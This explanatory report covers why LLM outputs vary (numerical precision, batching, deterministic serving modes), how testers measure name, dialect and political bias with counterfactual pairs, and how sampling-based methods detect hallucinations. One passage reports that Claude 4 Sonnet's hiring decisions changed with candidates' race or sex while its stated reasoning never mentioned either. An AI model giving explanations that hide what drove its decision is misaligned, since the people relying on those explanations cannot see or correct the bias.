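The greedy-decoding results are much stronger evidence that precision matters. When Yuan and colleagues switched to FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, the share of diverging answers on the 500 problems fell from more than 90% to 2.2%. But FP32 uses roughly twice as much memory as BF16 and takes about twice as long to run. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

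Higher precision makes near-ties rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results, but only across GPUs of the same type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which gives identical results across GPU types by using only operations that follow a common arithmetic standard. Operators should also record the number format, because greedy output can change with it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a low-overhead way to reduce the differences in output between formats, but it does not guarantee identical output.

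Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe MarginGate, which keeps the fast kernels and recomputes a token only when the leading logits are close. For Llama 3.1 8B, it had to recompute about 19% of the tokens to make whole answers repeatable. They tried to reduce this work by training their small model to leave larger gaps between the leading logits. The share of maths answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining token flips occurred at gaps of about the same size as before, so the training made flips rarer but couldn't guarantee that none would occur.

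### What serving software offers

Operators who run open models no longer have to write such kernels themselves, because SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, both include a deterministic mode that is off by default.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of Qwen3-8B with prompts run in batches of varying size and content. Over 50 trials, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while deterministic mode always produced one. Deterministic mode slowed two of the three attention programs by 34% on average and the third by 45–55%. LMSYS compares its 34% with a 62% slowdown at Thinking Machines Lab, but the two tests used different workloads, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

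According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode also works at temperatures above zero, where the same seed always gives the same response.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta version. It runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers list the models on which they have tested it, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM adds their partial results in a fixed order.

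An operator should still check the mode on their own machines. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested small models with the first version of vLLM's mode and found that none was batch-invariant. However, they did not test the model that the developers used, and the software has since changed. To check the mode, an operator can submit a prompt alone, submit it again alongside other requests, varying their number and length, and compare the outputs token by token.

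### What an API customer cannot control

A customer who uses a model only through an API can keep the prompt and often the model version constant, but the provider chooses the hardware, number format and batch size, and usually doesn't disclose them.

With many recent models, the customer cannot set the temperature either. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run with reasoning off. Anthropic tells customers to omit the temperature for Claude Fable 5.2 and says that any temperature other than the default produces an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. OpenRouter says Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, so a tester using a reseller might see no error and wrongly believe that the temperature is zero.

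Some models, such as GPT-6 Luna, can run with reasoning off, which makes the temperature setting available again. Repeated requests at temperature zero would then reveal variation from arithmetic or an unannounced update. But the model may behave quite differently without reasoning, so the result might not apply to the version users get.

Some providers let users set a seed. Cohere says that repeating a seed in consecutive requests gives the same tokens, but that later updates to the model may invalidate the seed. A company that stores seeds for an audit should therefore store the answers too.

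For a model like GPT-6 Astra, customers can measure only the combined variation from sampling and arithmetic, by sending the same prompt many times. They can still isolate the effect of wording by repeating each wording and subtracting the disagreement between identical requests from the disagreement between different wordings. Alternating the wordings is best, because if customers send all the originals in the morning and all the paraphrases in the evening, a change in server load or an update could look like an effect of the paraphrase. Isolating the effect of wording is enough for most customers, because wording is the cause they can change.

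### What chaos means

Some researchers attribute unstable answers to chaos. In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, yet tiny differences in its starting point typically grow exponentially until they are no longer tiny. Mathematicians call this growth sensitive dependence on initial conditions. They measure its rate with the Lyapunov exponent:

λ = lim(t → ∞) lim(δ₀ → 0) (1/t) ln(|δₜ| / |δ₀|)

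Here δ₀ is the difference between two starting points and δₜ is the difference after t steps. A positive λ means the difference grows exponentially. Some definitions add conditions, such as requiring that the system eventually mixes all parts of its range.

A simple example is to repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1 and drop any whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Each step doubles a small difference between two numbers, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. A difference of one millionth grows to about a thousandth in 10 steps, and after 20 steps the two numbers are unrelated.

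The definition fits language models poorly because it requires arbitrarily small differences and a process that continues indefinitely. Two different generated texts differ by at least one token, and a single pass through a model has a fixed number of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Researchers can measure how much a difference grows over those layers, but a single large growth factor is not a Lyapunov exponent.

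### Three regimes inside a model

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured such growth in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They did not reword any prompts. Instead, they altered the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. They moved an embedding x by a small distance ε in a direction v and calculated

D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε,

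where f(x) is the last list of numbers before the logits. They call D the directional condition number. If D is 600, the output moves 600 times as far as the input. The results fall into three regimes, depending on the size of the change:

- **Constant:** rounding erases the change, and the output stays identical to the last bit. For one prompt, this held for changes up to about 10⁻¹⁰.
- **Chaotic:** the change is just large enough to survive, and rounding errors dominate the result. The output moves by similar amounts whatever the direction, and D can exceed a million.
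- **Signal-dominated:** the change is large enough, for instance 0.1, for its real effect to outweigh the rounding errors. Some directions then matter much more than others, as ordinary calculus predicts.

A condition number can reach a million even when the output barely moves, because the movement is divided by a tiny number. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and the output moves by 0.0001, D is a million. On ordinary prompts, these movements barely affected the choice of token. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the leading token's average advantage stayed the same to four decimal places. In the fourth, it was 0.535 on average and 0.504 at its lowest.

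One of their experiments also counts against a strict reading of "chaos". When they averaged 100 passes with tiny random changes, D fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the maximum of 615 derived using calculus for that prompt. The model seems to respond smoothly, apart from rounding noise.

### The near-tie experiment

Islam and colleagues also studied near-ties between tokens. They took the prompt "The capital of France is", which normally has a clear leading token, and altered its embedding until the top two logits were nearly equal. They then moved the embedding across a grid in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, up to 10⁻⁸ in each direction, and recorded which token had the highest logit at each of about 40,000 points.

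The winner differed in 15–16% of pairs of adjacent grid cells, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate regions. The winner would differ in fewer than 1% of pairs if a single straight boundary divided the grid, and in 50% if a coin toss decided each cell. Rounding near a tie therefore makes the outcomes very irregular, but not completely random.

This does not show that ordinary rewording produces chaos. The researchers constructed the tie, so the 16% is not an estimate of how often real prompts flip. Users also can't move an embedding by 10⁻⁸. Replacing a word swaps one embedding for another, which is a much larger change and probably belongs in the signal-dominated regime. Liu and Chu's paraphrases ended up about 70 units apart in the last layer of Llama 3.2-3B, whereas the largest movement from a microscopic change in Islam and colleagues' main tests was 0.015. The first figure is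 thousands of times larger, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

The experiments were also small, covering two models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, with only ten prompts per dataset for GPT-OSS-20B. Islam and colleagues suggest that numerical instability explains the 23–31% failure rates other researchers found in systems of cooperating agents, but they did not test such systems themselves, and agents can fail for many other reasons.

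### Why identical runs do not settle the wording question

A deterministic server always gives the same output for the same input, but it can give different outputs for differently worded inputs, even if they mean the same thing. Checksums, the short codes that computers use to verify files, are an extreme example. The same file always gives the same checksum, but changing one letter usually gives a completely different one.

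Greedy decoding can turn a tiny effect of wording on token probabilities into a different answer every time. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it approves an application, and "approve" has a probability of 52% under one wording and 48% under another. At temperature zero on a deterministic server, the first wording always leads to approval and the second always to refusal. With sampling at temperature 1, two runs disagree about half the time even with the same wording, and changing the wording between runs raises that rate by only (0.52 − 0.48)², or 0.16 percentage points.

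If the office runs the model at temperature zero, the applicant with the second wording will be refused every time. The sampled runs show that the model was almost equally likely to give either answer, whichever wording it was given, so making the wording clearer may help less than sending such close cases to an officer. A tester who controls the temperature should compare wordings both at zero and with sampling.

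## Testing whether answers depend on who is asking

When a model is almost evenly split between two decisions, the wording of an application can decide the outcome. If an applicant's name can also decide it, and other people from the same group are disadvantaged in the same way, the model has an unfair bias. Testers look for this bias with counterfactual pairs of inputs, which differ only in an attribute that should not matter.

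### Building the pairs

1. The people responsible for the task decide which attributes should not affect it.
2. The tester makes two versions of each case, changing the attribute everywhere it appears. A change from "Mr" to "Ms", for example, also requires new pronouns.
3. The tester submits each version several times, alternating between the two.
4. The tester compares the flip rate between the versions with the flip rate between identical reruns.

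Testers need to choose names carefully. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name can signal education, income and citizenship as well as sex or ethnicity. A tester who uses only one name for each group cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of that name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and gives men and women of the same race the same surname.

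Users can also reveal who they are by how they write. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that stating an identity and signalling it through dialect had different effects on the answers of two small open models, so a tester should try both. To test for political bias, the tester can put "I vote Republican" or "I vote Democrat" before the same factual question and check that the facts in the answer stay the same.

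### Flip rate and net gap

Suppose a hiring model receives 500 pairs of applications that are identical except for names associated with group A or group B. In b pairs, only the applicant from group A gets an interview, and in c pairs, only the applicant from group B does. With n pairs in total,

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net gap = (b − c) / n

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

| Only A gets an interview | Only B gets an interview | Flip rate | Net gap | z |
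|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 12% | 4 points | 2.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 12% | 12 points | 7.7 |

The z value comes from McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two answers differ. If the name had no systematic effect, a split at least as uneven as 40–20 would occur only about 1% of the time. The flip rate alone does not distinguish the three rows of the table.

Names can affect decisions even when the net gap is zero. A model might favour women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, so that the two effects cancel out. If decisions on identical applications also flip in 12% of reruns, run-to-run variation could explain the 30–30 split. If they flip in only 2%, the names are changing many individual decisions, and the tester should look at each type of job separately.

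Comparing flip rates can also miss a real bias. If a model approves group A 52% of the time and group B 48% of the time, changing the name barely raises the flip rate above that of rerunning the same prompt, but the net gap in approval rates is 4 points. Run-to-run variation favours neither group, so it creates no net gap on average, but it makes a small one harder to detect. With a flip rate of 12%, 500 pairs give the gap a standard error of about 1.5 points. It would take about 4,800 pairs for a 1-point gap to be twice its standard error.

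A model that always interviews group A and always rejects group B has perfect run-to-run consistency and an extreme unfair bias.

For scores and salaries, the tester can calculate two averages. One keeps the sign of each difference and shows which group benefits. The other ignores the sign, as in the measure that Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, call the counterfactual fairness gap:

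gap = (1/N) Σ |s(i, A) − s(i, B)|

Here s(i, A) and s(i, B) are the scores for the two versions of case i. If one pair differs by £1,000 in favour of A and another by £1,000 in favour of B, the signed average difference is zero, but the counterfactual fairness gap is £1,000.

### Individual and group fairness

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Counterfactual pairs test a strict form of it, because the two applicants in each pair differ only in the attribute being tested. Group fairness compares outcomes across whole groups. For example, demographic parity requires the same approval rate for each group, while equal opportunity requires the same rate among qualified people in each group.

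These standards can conflict even when a system applies its own rule correctly. Suppose a company interviews all applicants with at least five years' experience, and only those applicants. Of 100 applicants from each group, 60 in group A and 40 in group B have that experience. Changing a name never changes a decision, so the system passes the individual test. It also satisfies equal opportunity if five years' experience is the right definition of "qualified". But it interviews 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so it fails demographic parity.

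To equalise the rates, the company would have to treat some applicants with the same experience differently or change the requirement. Counterfactual pairs cannot show whether the job really needs five years' experience. The opposite conflict occurs in the 30–30 example, where both groups get the same number of interviews but 60 pairs of identical applicants get different decisions.

### Realistic hiring tests

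Early tests suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough. Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed this with simple prompts in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Each prompt contained a real IT résumé, with a name suggesting the candidate's race and sex, and one of four instructions against discrimination. The gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

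They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The instructions stayed in place, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

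When commercial models had to reason before deciding, the gap under Meta's description disappeared. It returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

Karvonen and Marks did not establish exactly why the instructions failed. They suspected Meta's statements about diversity, but removing those statements left gaps of similar size. A model instructed to ignore race still represents race internally, and that representation can affect its decision. The realistic prompts may also have put more candidates near the line between acceptance and rejection, where even a small effect from a name can change the outcome.

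The models' stated reasons did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either attribute. An employer therefore can't rely on a model's explanations instead of running paired tests.

### Does the direction of the bias stay the same?

The favoured group varies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications with names associated with Black or White people, and 13 of those models on 48,048 pairs that differed in the candidate's sex. In the table, a positive gap favours White or male candidates.

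| Model | Racial gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. All the later models had either no significant racial gap or one in favour of Black candidates, the largest being 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations. The later results are convincing because they cover models from many companies, but one model is weak evidence about the whole 2023 generation.

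The researchers assumed that every decision was repeatable at temperature zero, but this is often untrue on commercial servers. Their flip rates, from 2.3% for Gemma-4-31B to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, may therefore include some arithmetic noise. The net gaps are more reliable because noise should not favour any group.

Testing many models also makes false positives more likely. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is about 51%. The racial gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.4-mini's result is encouraging, but the prompts didn't describe the company's culture, one of the details that brought out hidden gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

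Salary estimates may show a different bias from interview decisions. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the men's versions higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Telling the model to act as a senior expert with fairness training did not remove the gap.

But the two versions differed in the candidate's description as well as sex. One called "Mrs. Emily Walker" an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the other called "Mr. Ryan Allen" a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effects, the researchers swapped the descriptions between men and women on 300 résumés. When DeepSeek acted as an ordinary recruiter, its estimate was 1.47% higher with the man's name, title and pronouns, and 1.03% higher with the description written for the man. For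 GPT-4o-mini, only the description had a significant effect.

Some of that second effect may be reasonable, since a technical lead and a people manager do different work. But the effect could still disadvantage women if employers and referees tend to describe equally qualified women in less technical terms.

### Dialect

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed that language models attributed more negative traits to people who wrote tweets in African American English than to people who wrote equivalent tweets in Standard American English. Neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem.

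Kondapally and colleagues applied the same idea to three later models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, using 2,019 pairs of tweets with one version of each in African American English. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They took the most common score from five runs, which reduces run-to-run variation. All three models rated the African American English versions less favourably on average, and the differences usually grew when the prompt included both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference rose by an average of 52%.

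A test that shows the model one applicant at a time may underestimate the bias of a system that ranks applicants against each other. The African American English tweets were originals, while paid workers wrote the standard versions, so some of the difference may come from the rewrites being tidier.

In the side-by-side test, naming the dialect increased the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found a stronger bias when the prompt named the dialect than when it only included text written in that dialect.

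Dialect can also affect how well a model answers. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each written in standard English and in African American English. Every model was less accurate overall in African American English, whether or not it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5's score fell from 91.1% in standard English to 88.0%, a net loss of about 37 correct answers.

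Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain such a uniform pattern, but unclear rewriting could also lower every model's score. Yang measured text similarity in two other collections to check that dialect versions keep their meaning, but such scores can miss a changed detail. Yang also tested whether the way models split unfamiliar spellings into tokens causes the gap. When nine smaller models received the text one character at a time, the gap widened for five and narrowed for four, so token splitting is probably not the main cause.

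### Political even-handedness

Political tests often vary the request rather than the user's identity. The tester pairs requests from opposite sides, such as for an essay supporting a policy and an essay opposing it. The two essays should reach different conclusions, so the tester has to compare their quality, tone and effort.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were similarly helpful and detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so small differences in score are hard to interpret.

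Using Claude to grade Claude is a concern. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude judge on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise, but judges can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one response sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) took a different approach. It used about 500 questions, with five political slants for each of 100 topics. The versions often asked different things. On immigration, for example, one asked why conservatives oppose immigrants and another asked about the costs of an open border. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5 grade each response separately for five faults:

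- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale where 0 means no bias. OpenAI reports that bias fell by about 30% with GPT-5. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the models more than strongly worded conservative ones.

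OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. Edwards (2025) argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that the details of the evaluation do not match OpenAI's talk of objectivity. The criticism seems fair, since amplifying a user's opinion is closer to sycophancy than to favouring a party.

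A newer, independent test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's measure misses differences in tone. The researchers asked models to praise and criticise matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. An LLM judge scored each pair of responses for equal framing and each response for helpfulness. The researchers also ran Anthropic's test on several models.

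| Model | Anthropic's test | Equal framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity under ten headings but began its reply on Islam by declining to attack the religion as a whole. The framing scores are averages of ratings on a three-point scale, so GPT-5.5's 38% is not the share of pairs it treated fairly. The researchers' "Helpfulness Consistency" score has a misleading name, because a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would get the same score as one that half-helped both.

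Questionnaires that place a model on a political map are less dependable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages under 300 combinations of conditions. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format significantly affected the result. A single position on the map may therefore depend as much on the questionnaire as on the model.

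### Is symmetry the same as neutrality?

Equal treatment of two sides is a reasonable test when people disagree about values, but it works less well when they disagree about facts. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, two equally confident essays would mislead the first user. The model should give both users the same facts, even though one side will like them less.

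Whether a model appears symmetrical also depends on who chooses the pairs. Phan and colleagues label Islam as a left-wing topic and Christianity as a right-wing one, which makes some sense in American politics but much less elsewhere. A model can also be symmetrical but unhelpful if it refuses everyone or agrees with everyone.

The middle position is not necessarily neutral either. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, by rewarding responses halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Its framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, but they acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people hold.

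Asking users is another option. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contested topics. Agreement across parties is useful evidence about how answers come across, but people can share a mistaken impression. Governments may also define neutrality themselves. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the US order on chatbot neutrality points to supporting the government's position on some contentious issues.

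Anthropic accepts that political bias has no agreed definition. A developer should therefore report willingness to help, framing and factual accuracy separately, because in a combined score a good result on one can offset a poor result on another.

### Removing the attribute

The simplest fix is to delete the attribute before the model receives the case. But other details, called proxies, may reveal it. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, anonymous résumés listed an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mainly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black universities.

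An employer can look for proxies by training a simple program to predict the deleted attribute from the rest of the file. If the predictions are accurate, proxies remain, and paired tests can show which of them change decisions. Deleting every proxy would also delete real qualifications, such as fluent Spanish for a job that needs it. The employer should keep the attribute in a separate record for auditors, who need it to compare outcomes between groups.

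Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the attribute inside the model instead. They recorded the model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text) for cases with names from each group. The difference between the two group averages gave a direction u. At every layer and token, they then adjusted the activation v:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and m is the midpoint between the groups' averages. If one group averaged 1 and the other 3, every activation would move to 2. They made this adjustment for both race and sex.

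The gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. The method also reduced the gaps linked to universities, even though the researchers had derived the directions from other data. On a general knowledge test, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. These results are much stronger evidence than those for instructions, but the study covered only two racial groups and two sexes. Customers who use a model through an API can't apply the method because they can't edit the model's activations.

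*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a similar method, adjusting activations so that models would continue text in the user's dialect instead of switching to standard English. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, and the models' standard English remained largely fluent.

Further training has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each African American English tweet the score it had given the standard version. The differences shrank for some traits and grew for others. The paper is inconsistent about intelligence, which it lists among the successes in its introduction but among the failures in its results.

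Making answers more stable can increase unfair bias. Suppose a model approves applicants from group A 60% of the time and applicants from group B 40% of the time, a gap of 20 points. If the operator runs each case 11 times and takes the majority decision, each applicant gets a more repeatable answer, but the approval rates become about 75% and 25%, a gap of about 50 points.

### When the attribute matters

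In medicine, deleting an attribute can be dangerous. A doctor who sees a 30-year-old woman with sudden abdominal pain should consider an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. If the software deletes her sex, the model may miss this diagnosis. The right test here is equivariance, because the list of possible diagnoses should change with the patient's sex in a way that doctors can specify in advance.

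Other parts of the answer should still match. If a man and a woman have the same wrist fracture and no relevant difference in their medical history, they should get the same pain relief and wait equally long. A tester can score these parts separately instead of asking whether the whole answer changed.

The medical record should also state directly whether the patient could be pregnant, because a first name is a poor substitute for that information. The tester can then change the name while keeping the medical facts the same, and any difference in the answers beyond run-to-run variation would need an explanation other than the medical facts.

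## Detecting unstable answers while a system is in use

When a system is in use, there is no reference answer to check against, and the user usually sees only one answer. The software can still send the model the same question again in the background and compare the answers. Researchers developed this approach to find hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It can detect only hallucinations that change from one answer to the next, not ones that the model repeats every time.

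### Comparing an answer with further samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a simple method that needs neither an external database nor the model's token probabilities. The software samples several more answers to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original answer by how well the new ones support it. If the original gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and the others give 1928, 1935 and 1941, that sentence scores poorly. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes three ways to measure support: comparing the texts' numerical representations, their answers to the same questions, or the word sequences they share.

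Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples are spread over different meanings. The method became well known through Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which appeared in *Nature*. One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", about a cancer drug. A model sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. They call false claims that vary arbitrarily like this confabulations. Their procedure has three steps:

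1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?"
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups, where p(k) is the share of answers in group k:

H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

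The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum, which would turn 0.90 into 0.39.

This version only counts answers, so it works through any API. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but the two performed similarly. Both need random sampling, so an operator who gives users greedy answers has to draw the comparison samples separately.

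### Accuracy and cost

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. They scored each detector by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Three alternatives scored 0.69 to 0.70: entropy over the exact wording, a classifier trained on the model's activations, and asking the model whether its answer was true.

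In about a fifth of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, semantic entropy rated the wrong answer as safer. AUROC doesn't measure the share of errors a detector catches, which depends on the threshold the operator sets. The models tested are also old, the largest being LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters.

Generating ten extra samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and grouping them by meaning adds more. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, which takes 9 comparisons if all ten answers mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison needs up to two entailment checks, one in each direction. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for these checks because its results agreed well with human judgements, but a much smaller specialised model can also do them.

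### Cheaper signals

Some detectors avoid the extra samples by reading the model's activations as it answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists semantic entropy probes, which are small classifiers that do this, and similar probes for long answers. It also cites evidence that activations can show that a question is unanswerable even when the model invents an answer. But an API customer cannot read activations, and a trained classifier may not work on new topics. Farquhar and colleagues tested one that became less accurate when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

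Token probabilities are another signal that takes little compute to use. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine the average and highest token entropy of a single answer into one score. Over ten models and eight sets of questions, they found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that need several samples. This is a promising way to reduce compute for operators who can see token probabilities, but OpenAI, for example, does not provide them for GPT-6 Astra. Operators can instead use a separate open model to calculate probabilities for the same text, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this captures the second model's uncertainty, not the first's.

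*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) argues that converting logits to probabilities discards useful information. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0. The method groups answers by meaning and scores the groups from the raw logits instead of probabilities. The paper reports significantly better detection on several benchmarks.

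### Asking again in different words

To check whether an answer also depends on the wording, the software can rewrite the user's question in several ways and ask each version. It could then score the pairwise agreement between the answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) uses this score on benchmarks and counts a question as stable if it reaches 0.8.

The number of versions affects how strict this threshold is. With five versions, one different answer leaves 6 of the 10 pairs in agreement, so the question fails. With ten versions, it leaves 36 of 45 pairs in agreement, exactly 0.8, so the question passes.

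Nobody can review the paraphrases while a user waits, so some warnings will come from a paraphrase that changed the question's meaning. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives an example in which Gemini was asked whether the clothes in a picture matched and answered that they didn't really, but when asked whether they went well together, it described the outfit as ordinary casual wear. Clothes can go well together without matching, so both answers may be reasonable.

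Systems that search for documents before answering have another source of variation, because different paraphrases of a question can retrieve different documents. When Ganesh and colleagues added a search step, more answers became reliably correct, but some errors that had been the same under every wording began to vary for this reason. An operator can test for this by repeating the check with the documents held fixed.

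### False answers that never vary

If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same false answer in every sample. The entropy is then 0, just as it is for a fact the model gets right every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover such systematic errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave identical output in all ten test runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share would be higher if outputs with the same meaning but different wording were also counted as identical.

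Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error. They counted an error as repeated if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's greedy answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
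| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of these errors, which the researchers selected because the samples agreed. Its scores can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary, which makes them look riskier than the repeated errors. The drop for the probes is more informative because they read activations instead of comparing samples, and they were still worse at detecting repeated errors.

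A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this trend has continued in newer models, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

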